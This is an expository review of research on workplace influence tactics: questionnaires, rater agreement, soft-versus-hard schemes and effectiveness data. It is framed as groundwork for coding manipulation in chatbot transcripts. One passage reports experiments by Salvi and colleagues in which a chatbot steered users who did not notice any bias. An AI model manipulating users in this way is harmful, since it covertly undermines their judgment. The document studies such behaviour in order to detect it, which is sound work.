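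Wisecarver and colleagues mention longer lists, one by Levine and Wheeless with 53 tactics and one by Rhoads with more than 160, and suggest that the right level of detail depends on what the researcher wants to know. Some of the extra categories would be useful for coding what chatbots say. Scarcity, one of psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion, covers time limits and claims that an opportunity is rare. Online shops use it all the time, but it has no obvious place on Yukl's list. A coder could use it to label a chatbot's statement that only two jackets are left.

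## How well do the questionnaires capture what people do?

In the POIS, which comes from Kipnis's line of research, sources report on how they themselves influence others at work. In the IBQ-G, the general version of Yukl's Influence Behavior Questionnaire (IBQ), targets report on someone who tries to influence them.

| | POIS, Form M | IBQ-G, target version |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The source | The target |
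| About whom | The source's own behaviour towards their boss | One person who tries to influence the target, such as their boss |
| Number of tactics | 6 | 11 |
| Items per tactic | 2 to 6 | 4 |
| Answer | How often, on a five-point scale | How often, on a five-point scale |

The current edition of the first questionnaire, Kipnis and Schmidt's *Profiles of Organizational Influence Strategies* (1999), has separate forms for influencing a manager (Form M), a co-worker and a subordinate. On Form M, Priya would read short descriptions of behavior, such as acting humble or demanding something, and mark how often she uses each with her boss. She would also report what she does if her boss resists.

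Tom would rate 44 items. In paraphrase, one consultation item is whether Priya invites him to improve a draft plan, and one pressure item is whether she keeps checking that he has done what she asked. The lowest rating means he can't remember her ever using the tactic with him.

Neither form covers a particular conversation. Tom has to think back over his dealings with Priya, decide which of them count, and choose a rating such as "occasionally" or "very often". He may include a friendly remark she made without wanting anything, and leave out a compliment that influenced him.

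### Too few items, or the wrong ones

Researchers first check whether the items on a scale go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from the Krippendorff's alpha used for coders. It depends on the number of items (k) and the average correlation between them (r):

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Among the 59 production and clerical workers in their 1988 study, Kipnis and Schmidt found alphas of 0.76 for bargaining, 0.71 for friendliness, 0.70 for reason, 0.65 for both assertiveness and higher authority, and 0.54 for coalition. Only the first three scales reached 0.70, the minimum under a common rule of thumb.

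Coalition scored lowest mainly because it had only two items, one about getting support from co-workers and one about getting it from subordinates. By the formula, those two items correlated at about 0.37. The six friendliness items had a lower average correlation, about 0.29, but friendliness scored higher because its scale was three times as long. The item about subordinates also suited this sample poorly, since few production and clerical workers have any.

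In 1990 Chester Schriesheim and Timothy Hinkin re-examined the items from the 1980 study. As Mullaney recounts, they had experts judge which tactic each item measured, then surveyed a new sample of subordinates about how they influenced their bosses. They concluded that mixing answers about bosses, peers and subordinates might have distorted the 1980 results. They also thought that some items didn't fit their tactics and that the factors weren't distinct enough. Their revised questionnaire dropped sanctions and blocking and kept three items for each of the other six tactics. It became the usual questionnaire for studies of upward influence.

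Much like coders, the experts had to read a description of behaviour and assign it to a category. If experts can't place an item, coders may also have trouble placing similar sentences in a transcript.

Shorter scales tend to be less reliable, though. Three items that correlate at 0.29 give an alpha of only 0.55, and they would need to correlate at about 0.44 to reach 0.70. Hochwarter and colleagues (2000) tested the 18 items on four independent samples in *A reexamination of Schriesheim and Hinkin's (1990) measure of upward influence*. Some reliabilities were too low, and some items correlated with factors in ways the design didn't predict. The team concluded that the field needed a better measure of upward influence.

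The original Form M did better in a German sample of 254 employees, where every item loaded significantly on its intended factor. But that is a fairly easy test to pass, since an item can load significantly and still measure the tactic weakly.

Replacement questionnaires have not been widely adopted. Mullaney found in 2011 that nobody but the original developers had used any of the independent questionnaires that had appeared since 1990. *Construction and Validation of the Interpersonal Influence Tactics Circumplex (IIT-C) Scales* starts from a theory of how people relate to each other, a two-dimensional model of interpersonal behaviour, instead of from workplace stories. It criticises the existing measures for their varying definitions and lack of a unifying theory.

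Alpha can't show whether people describe themselves accurately, because someone can exaggerate consistently. Kipnis and Schmidt considered whether their Shotguns, who reported using every tactic a lot, might simply tend to agree with any item, and their Bystanders to disagree. They rejected this explanation because the two groups weren't at opposite ends on performance ratings, pay and stress. Tacticians were usually at one of the ends instead. They also pointed out that bosses rated the four groups differently, so the answers apparently reflected something other people could see. This is reasonable evidence that the answers contain some information, but the bosses rated performance, so nobody checked whether the Shotguns really made more demands.

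### Are the IBQ's tactics really separate?

An exploratory factor analysis in 2002 suggested adding two tactics, apprising and collaboration, to Yukl's questionnaire. In their 2005 study of these additions, Yukl and colleagues also compared the tactics on how often people used them, whether they used them more with subordinates or peers, and how well they worked. The new tactics differed from the older ones in ways the team had expected. These differences are stronger evidence that the tactics are distinct than factor analysis alone, because survey items can group together just by having similar wording.

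Mullaney reanalysed data from one of several groups in the 2008 validation of the IBQ-G. In that group, 70 MBA students with full-time jobs rated their bosses' tactics and answered two questions about commitment (alpha of about 0.80). Two or three weeks later, they rated their working relationship with the boss on a separate seven-item scale. The table shows how nine of the tactics correlated with commitment and with the relationship rating.

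| Tactic | Commitment | Working relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Consultation | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Inspirational appeals | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Ingratiation | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Exchange | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Personal appeals | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| Legitimating | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Coalition | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Pressure | −0.15 | −0.30 |

With 70 people, a correlation must be about 0.24 or stronger to be statistically significant. The correlations for the first three tactics are much stronger than that in both columns, while the one for pressure is significant only for the working relationship. This pattern makes sense, which supports the questionnaire.

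Each subordinate supplied all the ratings, so one who likes the boss may remember more consultation, report more commitment and rate the relationship more highly, even if the boss treats everyone alike. The gap of two or three weeks reduces the effect of a passing mood but not of a settled opinion of the boss. One of the two commitment questions was also about how often the boss had successfully influenced the respondent, which could include cases of grudging compliance.

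A settled opinion might also explain why some of the tactics are hard to tell apart. Mullaney pooled 16 studies, with 1,774 respondents in total, in which subordinates rated their bosses on the older nine-tactic IBQ. Rational persuasion correlated at 0.65 with consultation and 0.64 with inspirational appeals, but only 0.10 with pressure. Measurement error lowers such figures, and researchers can correct for it by dividing by the square root of the two scales' reliabilities multiplied together. If both scales had a reliability of 0.80, which is an assumption for the sake of the example, the corrected correlation between rational persuasion and consultation would be:

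0.65 / √(0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 0.81

A confirmatory factor analysis can still find two separate tactics here, because it tests whether two factors fit better than one, and with enough respondents even a correlation of 0.81 is statistically distinguishable from 1. Tactics that are "distinct" by this test can overlap a great deal.

A more demanding approach uses two kinds of rater. A questionnaire has convergent validity if the raters agree about how much someone uses a given tactic, and discriminant validity if its scales distinguish between the tactics. Gerhard Blickle tested a short version of the IBQ this way in *Assessing Convergent and Discriminant Validity of the Influence Behavior Questionnaire* (1998), using self-ratings and peer ratings of how 479 German employees influenced their colleagues. The two kinds of rating agreed to some extent, which supported convergent validity. The results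 didn't support discriminant validity, because the nine scales didn't measure nine clearly different things.

The overlap also varies a lot between workplaces. In the studies Mullaney reanalysed, the correlation between rational persuasion and consultation was 0.80 among hospital physicians rating managers, 0.76 among Spanish police officers, and 0.33 among the 70 MBA students. Mullaney attributes the differences partly to real differences in culture and tasks, and partly to errors in how people remember and judge someone else's behaviour. One can't tell from the correlation alone whether hospital managers who gave good reasons also tended to consult, or whether physicians gave managers they respected high marks for both.

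### What the source remembers and the target doesn't

If the questionnaires recorded behaviour accurately, Priya's account of her tactics should match Tom's. In *Convergence of Agents' and Targets' Reports on Intraorganizational Influence Attempts* (2003), Blickle asked managers how they tried to influence their boss, a co-worker and a subordinate, and asked those three people how the manager tried to influence them. Everyone answered twice within two and a half months. There were 209 complete sets of four questionnaires, and agreement was "low but significant". Mullaney gives the correlations between the two sides:

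- rational persuasion: 0.18
- ingratiation: 0.21
- upward appeals: 0.04
- pressure: 0.17

A correlation of 0.2 means that the sources' answers account for about 4% of the variation in the targets' answers (0.2 squared). It is easier to see how little that is with a single pair. Suppose Priya's own answers put her in the top half of managers for ingratiation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that Tom's answers also put her in the top half is:

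1/2 + arcsin(0.2)/π ≈ 0.56

A coin toss would give 0.50. A researcher can detect the difference across hundreds of pairs, but for any one pair, Priya's answers are almost useless for predicting Tom's. The figure for upward appeals is 0.51, possibly because people can go to someone's boss without that person finding out.

People gave much the same answers the second time, so careless answering doesn't explain the gap. Each side seems to have had a stable but different view of what happened. The correlations can't show whose view was more accurate. Targets know what they experienced but have to guess at its purpose. Sources know the purpose, but they also have a reason to make themselves look good.

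Correlations also miss consistent differences in rating level. If every source gave a rating one point higher than the target did, the correlation would still be perfect. In 1996, Katherine Xin and Anne Tsui compared rating levels in matched pairs of bosses and subordinates. For five of the six tactics they measured, sources reported more influence than their targets did. Mullaney suggests that a target who agrees with a request from the start doesn't feel influenced. Sources may also count attempts that were too subtle for the target to notice, or overestimate their part in other people's decisions.

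Sources and targets may disagree about the kind of influence used as well as the amount. In 1986, Miriam Erez, Yeshayahu Rim and Idit Keider collected accounts from both groups, again using the Kipnis tactics. Sources mostly said they used strong tactics, which in this study included rationality as well as assertiveness, blocking and sanctions. Targets were more likely to describe weaker ones, such as ingratiation and exchange, which depend more on the target's cooperation. Sources said they wanted to get people to do their jobs or to improve performance, while targets more often said the source had wanted help; both accounts flatter the person giving them. When Yukl and Falbe repeated the Kipnis study in 1990 with both sources and targets, the sources' answers matched the original results better than the targets' did, so some of Kipnis's findings may depend on whom he asked.

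### Better agreement online

Agreement is sometimes better. In *Self-other Agreement on Influence Attempts in Virtual Organizations*, Staar and Janneck (2013) studied 243 groups of three people, mostly freelancers, who worked together in online networks. In each group, one person (the source) rated their own use of nine tactics to influence another (the target), and the target rated the source's use of the same tactics. The third person rated how the source influenced people in the network generally. A factor analysis then separated what the three ratings of each tactic had in common from each rater's general tendencies.

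Multiplying two raters' loadings on a tactic gives the correlation between them that the tactic accounts for. These are the results for five of the nine tactics:

| Tactic | Source and target | Source and third person | Target and third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Exchange | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Rational persuasion | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Inspirational appeals | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
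| Inspiring trust | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The 0.43 for rational persuasion is more than twice Blickle's 0.18, but some of the difference arises because the model removes measurement error, which a raw correlation includes. Agreement also depends heavily on the tactic. The assertiveness items cover open confrontation, showing displeasure and putting pressure on people, which are hard to miss. An attempt to seem trustworthy is much easier to mistake for ordinary good manners.

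Staar and Janneck offer several explanations for the agreement. Sources may have a fairly fixed style that everyone sees, shared software may make their messages visible to the whole network, and members may know each other unusually well because they choose whom to work with. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't record which channels people used. The sampling method may also have raised agreement, since each source listed the possible respondents and passed the questionnaire on to them. The sample of 243 groups is fairly small for a model with at least 90 parameters to estimate.

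This is still the closest parallel to someone coding a chatbot transcript, since the third person wasn't the target and most of the contact was online. It suggests that an outsider can recognise open pressure fairly well but subtler tactics much less well. But the third person could draw on experience of working with the source, which a coder with one transcript can't do.

### From remembered habits to single messages

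Priya reports how often she usually praises people before asking for something, and Tom reports how often he remembers her doing it. A coder instead decides whether a particular message contains praise that leads up to a request. So evidence that the questionnaires work doesn't show that the same categories will work on transcripts.

Even the factors found in questionnaire ratings may not apply to individual messages. Suppose two managers each give reasons in half of their requests and consult in the other half, never both at once. One makes 40 requests a month and the other makes 10. Subordinates would rate the first manager higher on both tactics, so the two ratings would be correlated even though the tactics never appear in the same message. A factor analysis of the ratings describes how managers differ, but someone writing a codebook needs to know how tactics combine within a message.

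Frequency ratings also give little weight to rare events. If Priya sent Tom one threatening message two years ago, and he has done whatever she asked ever since, he could truthfully answer that she very seldom threatens him. A coder reading that message would mark it as pressure. But the coder might not mark a later message in which Priya politely asks whether Tom remembers their earlier conversation, because the threat appears only in that earlier conversation.

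Questionnaires filled in by the target are least accurate when manipulation succeeds. In the book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, most of the people whom the chatbot steered reported no bias, so they would have rated it as a helpful assistant.

The questionnaires can still supply definitions and examples of behaviour for a codebook, but a team would have to test whether the categories work on transcripts. It could compare coders' labels with the instructions given to the model, which are the closest thing to the source's own account, and with what users say about the conversation afterwards. Because Blickle's managers and their targets agreed so little, the team should expect these records to differ and should decide beforehand which of them its labels are meant to match.

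## What makes a tactic soft or hard, and do the data show two groups?

The labels go back to a 1985 *Psychology Today* article by Kipnis and Schmidt, who classed assertiveness as hard, ingratiation as soft, and reason and exchange as rational. Mullaney, whose master's thesis traces the later versions, explains that researchers first formed such groups by looking at which tactics went together in their results, rather than by starting from a theory of hardness. Other researchers later proposed several theories, which classify some of the tactics differently.

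### Compulsion and power

Bennett Tepper and Chester Schriesheim ranked tactics by strength in 1991. A strong tactic, as Tepper and two other colleagues put it in 1993, "takes control over the situation and the target", so that the target has no chance to decline. Mullaney gives the order, from softest to hardest:

1. being friendly (ingratiation)
2. showing the target what to do
3. offering an exchange
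4. giving reasons
5. appealing to someone higher up
6. forming a coalition
7. threatening or punishing

Reasons rank as harder than flattery because they are more difficult to refuse. Tom can thank Priya for a compliment and still say no, but if she shows him that the old forecast was 12% out and that the company orders stock from it, he needs a reason of his own to refuse. The ranking has no natural dividing line, though. Reasons come fourth out of seven, so anyone who wants two groups has to decide whether to count them as soft or hard.

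In 1992, Falbe and Yukl instead classified tactics by the kind of power behind them. Hard tactics rely on authority and the power of a position, while soft tactics rely on personal power or share power with the target. They kept rational persuasion separate from both. Ronald Deluga had also related the distinction to power in 1991, suggesting, for example, that people use soft tactics when they have little power and want something for themselves. He also added coalitions and appeals to higher management to the hard group.

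According to *Power and Influence in Leadership*, position power includes formal authority and control over rewards, punishments, information and the physical workplace. Personal power comes from expertise, friendship and loyalty. By this test, citing a policy is hard because it relies on authority. Offering a bonus should be hard too, because it requires control over rewards.

The same chapter warns against overstating the distinction, since one kind of power adds to the other. For instance, a manager who controls information can use it to look more expert than anyone else. Relying on a position also differs from restricting someone's freedom. In two laboratory experiments with small groups, the psychologist Klocke varied hard and soft tactics separately from expert and position power. People in charge learned less about the task when they used hard tactics, whichever kind of power they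 had.

The power test is also hard to apply to chatbots. A bank's assistant has no position of its own, so a coder could count even a threat to close an account as soft unless they treated the bank's power as the assistant's. Falbe and Yukl's version, as Mullaney summarizes it, also describes hard tactics as impersonal and manipulative. Coders who used this description would assume a link between hardness and manipulation before anyone had tested it.

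### Kelman's three processes

In 1997 Steven Farmer and colleagues based the groups on a theory of why people accept influence that the social psychologist Herbert Kelman developed in the 1950s. Kelman's *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006) distinguishes three processes, which the table matches with Farmer's groups.

| Process | Why the target goes along | What gives the source power | When the new behaviour appears | Farmer's group |
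|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To gain a reward or approval, or avoid punishment or disapproval | Control over things the target needs | When the source can observe it | Hard |
| Identification | To keep up a relationship that is part of the target's self-image | Attractiveness | When the target has the relationship in mind | Soft |
| Internalization | Because the behaviour fits the target's own values | Credibility | Whenever those values are relevant | Rational |

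Tom might rebuild the forecast because Priya will complain about him otherwise (compliance), because he likes being the colleague she relies on (identification), or because he cares about accurate forecasts (internalization). Kelman's "compliance" is a motive and differs from the outcome of the same name, which means doing the minimum. Tom might comply in Kelman's sense and still do excellent work if Priya's threat frightens him enough.

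Kelman tested the theory in an experiment published in 1958. Black college freshmen each heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker seemed to control resources in one interview, to be attractive in another, and to be credible in a third. In the fourth, the speaker had none of these advantages. The students then filled in three attitude questionnaires: one that the speaker would be able to check, one that only reminded them of the speaker, and one with neither feature.

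The results fitted the theory. The speaker who controlled resources changed the students' answers only when that speaker could check them. The attractive speaker changed their answers when they had the speaker in mind, and the credible speaker changed them in every condition.

An earlier experiment, from Kelman's doctoral research, is closer to the distinction between hard and soft tactics. Seventh-grade students received a message about comic books that went against their own views, then wrote essays giving their opinions. Kelman strongly encouraged one group to agree with the message and offered them an attractive, guaranteed reward for it. He gave another group much more freedom. The first group agreed with the message more in their essays, but the second group changed their minds more, according to questionnaires from before and after.

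This theory explains more than the other tests, but a coder would find it hard to use. Farmer and colleagues sorted tactics by the process the source hopes to set off, which a transcript rarely reveals. *Power and Influence in Leadership* also points out that more than one process can occur at once.

Exchange fits the theory particularly badly. Someone who agrees to get a reward is complying, by Kelman's definition, and the reward in the comic book experiment was part of the condition that restricted choice. Both points would make exchange hard. Farmer and colleagues accepted that it could belong to any of the three groups, depending on the context, but classed it as soft in their study of influence on bosses.

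### Asking raters

In 1999, Barbara van Knippenberg and colleagues took a more direct approach by asking independent raters to judge how hard or soft each tactic was, and how friendly. They defined hard tactics as strong ones that minimise the target's freedom to choose. The raters judged assertiveness, blocking and coalition to be hard and unfriendly, and reason, ingratiation and exchange to be soft and friendly.

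Because the two sets of ratings divided the tactics in the same way, the raters may partly have judged how pleasant a tactic was. To test this, researchers would need friendly tactics that leave the shopper little choice, such as an assistant cheerfully announcing that it has already ordered the jacket, and rude ones that leave the choice open, such as an assistant saying "Buy it or don't."

People also seem to treat the two groups differently when they use them. Van Knippenberg and Steensma (2003), in *Future Interaction Expectation and the Use of Soft and Hard Influence Tactics*, report an experiment in which people used less influence if they expected to deal with the target again, with the largest drop in hard tactics. The researchers suggest that people avoid hard tactics because they strain relationships. They define soft tactics as giving the target "more latitude" than hard ones,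 which makes hardness a matter of degree.

A general rating of a tactic can't show how much freedom a particular target has. Tom could easily ignore Priya's compliment if she were a peer, but he might find it harder if she were his boss and his appraisal were next week. "Freedom" could also mean the options Tom really has, the options he thinks he has, or the options an observer, such as a coder reading a transcript, guesses he has.

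### Two tactics that change sides

Mullaney condensed the literature into five ways of sorting the nine tactics on the older version of the IBQ. Each column in the table has the name of a representative study, except for one combination for which the thesis lists no study.

| Tactic | Van Knippenberg and colleagues (1999) | No study listed | Kipnis and Schmidt (1985) | Farmer and colleagues (1997) | Falbe and Yukl (1992) |
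|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspirational appeals | Soft | Soft | Soft | Soft | Soft |
| Consultation | Soft | Soft | Soft | Soft | Soft |
| Ingratiation | Soft | Soft | Soft | Soft | Soft |
| Personal appeals | Soft | Soft | Soft | Soft | Soft |
| Rational persuasion | Soft | Soft | Rational | Rational | Rational |
| Exchange | Soft | Hard | Rational | Soft | Hard |
| Coalition | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
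| Legitimating | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Pressure | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Only rational persuasion and exchange change groups from one scheme to another. The agreement on the other seven tactics is a little less impressive than it looks, because the van Knippenberg, Kipnis and Farmer schemes covered only tactics from Kipnis's list. Consultation, for example, wasn't on that list, so Mullaney had to extend the schemes to it. Lynn McFarland and colleagues also disagreed about some of the hard tactics, saying in a 2002 study of job interviews that coalition, legitimating and exchange were neither hard nor soft.

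Whether exchange counts as soft or hard depends on the test used. If Priya offers to take Tom's client calls next week, he can turn her down, so the offer is soft if the test is the target's freedom to refuse. If Priya were his boss and offered a bonus, she would be using the power of her position, so the offer would be hard if that is the test. Kipnis and Schmidt presumably called exchange rational because a bargain gives the target something to weigh up.

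These schemes never class rational persuasion as hard, but it matters whether they give it its own group. Some accounts treat rational persuasion as the opposite of manipulation, so a codebook that groups it with flattery loses a distinction that coders may need.

Other splits would group the tactics differently. In 2006 Sharon Clarke and Katie Ward divided them into transformational tactics, which fit a leadership style that aims to inspire people, and transactional tactics, which fit a style based on rewards and penalties. They put rational persuasion in the transactional group with pressure. None of the five schemes covers apprising and collaboration, the two newest tactics on Yukl's list, so a team that uses all eleven tactics would have to place these two itself.

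### Pooling sixteen studies

In the first study of the thesis, Mullaney tested which of the five schemes best fitted the 16 pooled samples of subordinates' ratings, which came from 1,774 people. The samples ranged from 40 to 194 people, and each covered at least three of the nine tactics. Only eight samples, with 713 people in total, covered all nine.

These are the pooled correlations, which give more weight to larger samples.

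| | Rational persuasion | Inspirational appeals | Consultation | Ingratiation | Exchange | Personal appeals | Coalition | Legitimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspirational appeals | 0.64 | | | | | | | |
| Consultation | 0.65 | 0.59 | | | | | | |
| Ingratiation | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.49 | | | | | |
| Exchange | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 | | | | |
| Personal appeals | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.54 | | | |
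| Coalition | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.42 | | |
| Legitimating | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.58 | |
| Pressure | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

If rational persuasion and exchange both count as soft, as in van Knippenberg's scheme, the average correlation is 0.49 among the six soft tactics, 0.45 among the three hard ones, and 0.29 between a soft tactic and a hard one. Tactics in the same group do correlate more strongly with each other, so the split reflects a real pattern in the ratings.

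Individual pairs of tactics fit the two groups less neatly. Ingratiation, a soft tactic, correlates at 0.49 with rational persuasion, which is also soft, and at 0.40 with coalition, which is hard. Exchange correlates more strongly with coalition (0.53) than with rational persuasion (0.37) or consultation (0.36). Pressure correlates weakly with most of the other tactics, and its correlations range from 0.04 with consultation to 0.40 with legitimating.

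The table also suggests a finer grouping. Rational persuasion, inspirational appeals and consultation correlate with one another at about 0.6. Ingratiation, exchange and personal appeals, which involve praise, favours and friendship, correlate at a little over 0.5. But ingratiation correlates even more strongly with inspirational appeals, so these groups would overlap as well. Mullaney didn't test this grouping, because none of the five schemes includes it.

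### Does a two-group model fit?

A confirmatory factor analysis calculates what the correlations would be if a scheme were right, then compares them with the observed ones. The table above has 36 correlations. A two-group scheme has to reproduce them from ten numbers: a loading for each of the nine tactics and one correlation between the soft and hard factors. That leaves 26 degrees of freedom, which are the ways the scheme could be wrong.

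Chi-square (χ²) measures the total mismatch. It rises with the sample size, so Mullaney also used several other measures, including these:

- **RMSEA** (root mean square error of approximation) is the mismatch per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size. Lower is better, and the thesis treats values below 0.08 as acceptable.
- **CFI** (comparative fit index) shows how much of the mismatch disappears compared with a model in which no tactic is related to any other. The thesis looks for values above 0.90, out of a maximum of 1.
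- **SRMR** (standardized root mean square residual) is the typical gap between the predicted and actual correlations. A common rule of thumb is 0.08 or less.

For the scheme in which rational persuasion and exchange are both soft, RMSEA works out as:

√((364.19 − 26) / (26 × (1,774 − 1))) ≈ 0.086

These are the results for all five schemes, and for a model that puts every tactic in a single group:

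| Scheme | χ² (degrees of freedom) | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 511 (27) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Two groups, exchange soft (van Knippenberg) | 364 (26) | 0.086 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Two groups, exchange hard | 396 (26) | 0.090 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Three groups, exchange rational (Kipnis and Schmidt) | 318 (24) | 0.083 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Three groups, exchange soft (Farmer) | 356 (25) | 0.086 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
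| Three groups, exchange hard (Falbe and Yukl) | 393 (25) | 0.091 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

Kipnis and Schmidt's original three-group scheme had the best fit statistics, but its rational and soft factors correlated at 1.00, leaving only two distinct groups. Mullaney therefore chose the two-group model with exchange on the soft side.

That model fits clearly better than a single group. Adding one parameter, the correlation between the factors, cuts chi-square by 147, far more than chance would explain, but raises the CFI only from 0.90 to 0.93. None of the schemes meets the thesis's standard for RMSEA, although the confidence interval for the chosen model, 0.078 to 0.094, just includes acceptable values. Mullaney judged the fit adequate.

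The SRMR of 0.12 indicates more serious errors. Multiplying the loadings of rational persuasion (0.82) and exchange (0.73) gives a predicted correlation of 0.60 between the two tactics, but the observed correlation is 0.37. Exchange is a much less typical soft tactic than its loading implies.

The case for putting rational persuasion in the soft group isn't decisive either. Farmer's scheme treats rational persuasion as a separate factor. That factor correlated at 0.81 with the soft factor, and the scheme fit the data about as well overall. Mullaney's choice is simpler, but someone with a reason to keep rational persuasion separate could do so without contradicting these data.

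### Two groups that overlap

In the chosen model, the soft and hard factors correlate at 0.72, so they share about half their variation (0.72² = 0.52). If the scores follow a normal distribution, a boss in the top half for soft influence has about a 76% chance of being in the top half for hard influence too.

In the ratings, bosses who use soft tactics a lot also tend to use hard tactics a lot, even though the words "soft" and "hard" suggest opposite ends of a scale. These bosses may make more requests overall, or they may choose to mix the two kinds. Mullaney cites evidence that people often combine tactics, and *Hard, Soft or Ambidextrous*, a study of 172 middle managers and their 68 supervisors, found that frequent use of both kinds went with better and steadier performance. Subordinates who tend to give high ratings for everything would also raise the correlation.

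A single message can still be labeled soft or hard. Priya's "Sam and Leila both think we need a new one" can count as hard even if she also consults Tom. But a team that compares chatbots should count soft and hard tactics separately, because a single score wouldn't show that a model uses a lot of both. It should also record each tactic by name, so that it can switch exchange from one group to the other and see whether the results change.

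Pressure is a bigger problem for the label. It should be the clearest example of a hard tactic, yet its loading on the hard factor is only 0.43, compared with 0.79 for both coalition and legitimating. Squaring these loadings shows that the factor accounts for 18% of the variation in pressure and 62% in each of the other two. The hard score therefore depends mostly on how often bosses cite rules and other people's support. A chatbot could score high by quoting the returns policy and customer reviews, without making any demands.

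### How far the result travels

The overlap between soft and hard influence varies a lot between workplaces. Mullaney also fitted the two-group model separately to three of the samples that had measured all nine tactics. The soft and hard factors correlated at 0.59 among hospital physicians rating managers, 0.28 among Spanish police officers and 0.30 among MBA students with full-time jobs. In the last two samples, the factors shared less than a tenth of their variation, so they were much more distinct than in the pooled data.

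Some tactics also grouped differently from sample to sample. Among the MBA students, exchange loaded at only 0.21 on the soft factor and correlated more strongly with pressure (0.40) than with rational persuasion (0.03), so in that sample it looked more like a hard tactic. Across all the studies that measured both consultation and pressure, the correlation between them ranged from −0.65 to 0.29 and was negative in five samples and positive in eight. The −0.65 came from the smallest sample, of 40 people, so chance may account for some of the range.

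Mullaney tested whether one set of correlations could describe all 16 samples. The RMSEA was 0.14 and the CFI 0.89, both outside the thesis's limits. Mullaney called the samples marginally similar and kept them all. The pooled table is still a useful average, but the correlations in a codebook team's own setting may not match it.

This is a master's thesis, and its evidence for two groups has not become a standard result in the field. It prints the data from all 16 samples, so anyone can repeat the analysis with a different scheme. In another master's thesis, from 1992, Dong found something similar using Kipnis's questionnaire with managers and working students. One factor analysis reduced the eight tactics to five patterns, and a second reduced those to two general strategies, which Dong called "weak indirect" and "strong direct". Two groups therefore also appeared with a different questionnaire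 and with people describing their own behaviour, although Dong's names add another criterion, directness.

Mullaney's data cover only bosses' influence on subordinates, as subordinates saw it. A boss always has authority to fall back on, which probably makes any threat to a subordinate's freedom more noticeable. Peers have no such authority over each other, and a shop's chatbot has none over a customer, so the tactics could group differently in those cases.

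Mullaney concludes that the two factors differ in how much they threaten the target's freedom. The ratings fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because subordinates reported how often their bosses used each tactic, not how free they felt to refuse. The hard tactics may also group together because they are impersonal, or because people who dislike their boss remember more of them. A better test would ask targets, right after a request, whether they could have said no.

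## Do soft tactics get better results than hard ones?

Soft tactics win commitment much more often than hard ones, but the evidence that they meet less resistance is weaker. The best-known figures come from the 1992 study in which Falbe and Yukl analysed accounts of influence attempts from the people on the receiving end. They coded what the source did into nine tactics and classified each outcome as commitment, compliance or resistance. Open Education Alberta's *What is Influence?*, a textbook chapter, gives these results from the study:

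| Tactic | Commitment | Compliance | Resistance | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspirational appeals | 90% | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Consultation | 55% | 27% | 18% | 2% |
| Exchange | 42% | 33% | 25% | 7% |
| Personal appeals | 42% | 33% | 25% | 7% |
| Ingratiation | 31% | 28% | 41% | 6% |
| Rational persuasion | 23% | 30% | 47% | 54% |
| Coalition | 3% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| Pressure | 3% | 41% | 56% | 6% |
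| Legitimating | 0% | 56% | 44% | 13% |

The rows for exchange and personal appeals have the same figures in all four columns. One is probably a copying error, so neither is safe to quote.

The 90% success rate for inspirational appeals is also uncertain, because it comes from only 2% of the incidents. If it represents nine successes out of ten, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. People mostly combine inspirational appeals with other tactics, so few incidents involve the tactic alone.

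The next table averages across the tactics in each group, giving more weight to the common ones. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Group | Commitment | Compliance | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, without rational persuasion | 44% | 29% | 26% |
| Rational persuasion | 23% | 30% | 47% |
| Soft, with rational persuasion | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| Hard | 1% | 50% | 49% |

Hard tactics almost never produced commitment, however one classifies rational persuasion. That classification does affect the comparison of resistance rates a lot, because rational persuasion made up more than half of the incidents. Targets resisted it 47% of the time, slightly more often than they resisted an appeal to the rules (44%).

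Which group of tactics did better therefore depends on whether the source needs commitment or only compliance. Citing a policy is a poor way for Priya to get a careful forecast from Tom, but it works about as well as an argument if she only wants his expenses by noon. Wisecarver and colleagues make the same point about soldiers, who sometimes need quick compliance, but they found no research on whether a source can get compliance faster than commitment.

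### Later studies and the meta-analyses

Yukl and Tracey's field study, also from 1992, measured how committed targets were to the tasks they were given and, with a single question on a nine-point scale, how effective they thought the manager was overall. Wisecarver and colleagues report that rational persuasion, inspirational appeals and consultation were associated with the most commitment and the highest ratings. Pressure, coalition and legitimating tactics were associated with less commitment and lower ratings. Ingratiation and exchange worked moderately well on subordinates and peers, but not on bosses.

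Rational persuasion did much better in the questionnaire study than in the incident study. One likely explanation is that people often open with a brief, weak reason, and the incident study counted every such attempt. A questionnaire measures how often a manager gives reasons in general, so managers who argue well and often may score highest.

In *Power and Influence in Leadership*, Yukl sums up this and later research by rating the general effectiveness of all eleven tactics:

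- **High:** rational persuasion, inspirational appeals, consultation and collaboration
- **Moderate:** apprising, ingratiation, exchange and personal appeals
- **Low to moderate:** coalition
- **Low:** legitimating and pressure

Yukl describes collaboration and apprising as soft, so the ranking runs from soft to hard. But he adds that results also depend on the power and skill of the person using the tactic, the request, and whether the target finds the tactic socially acceptable.

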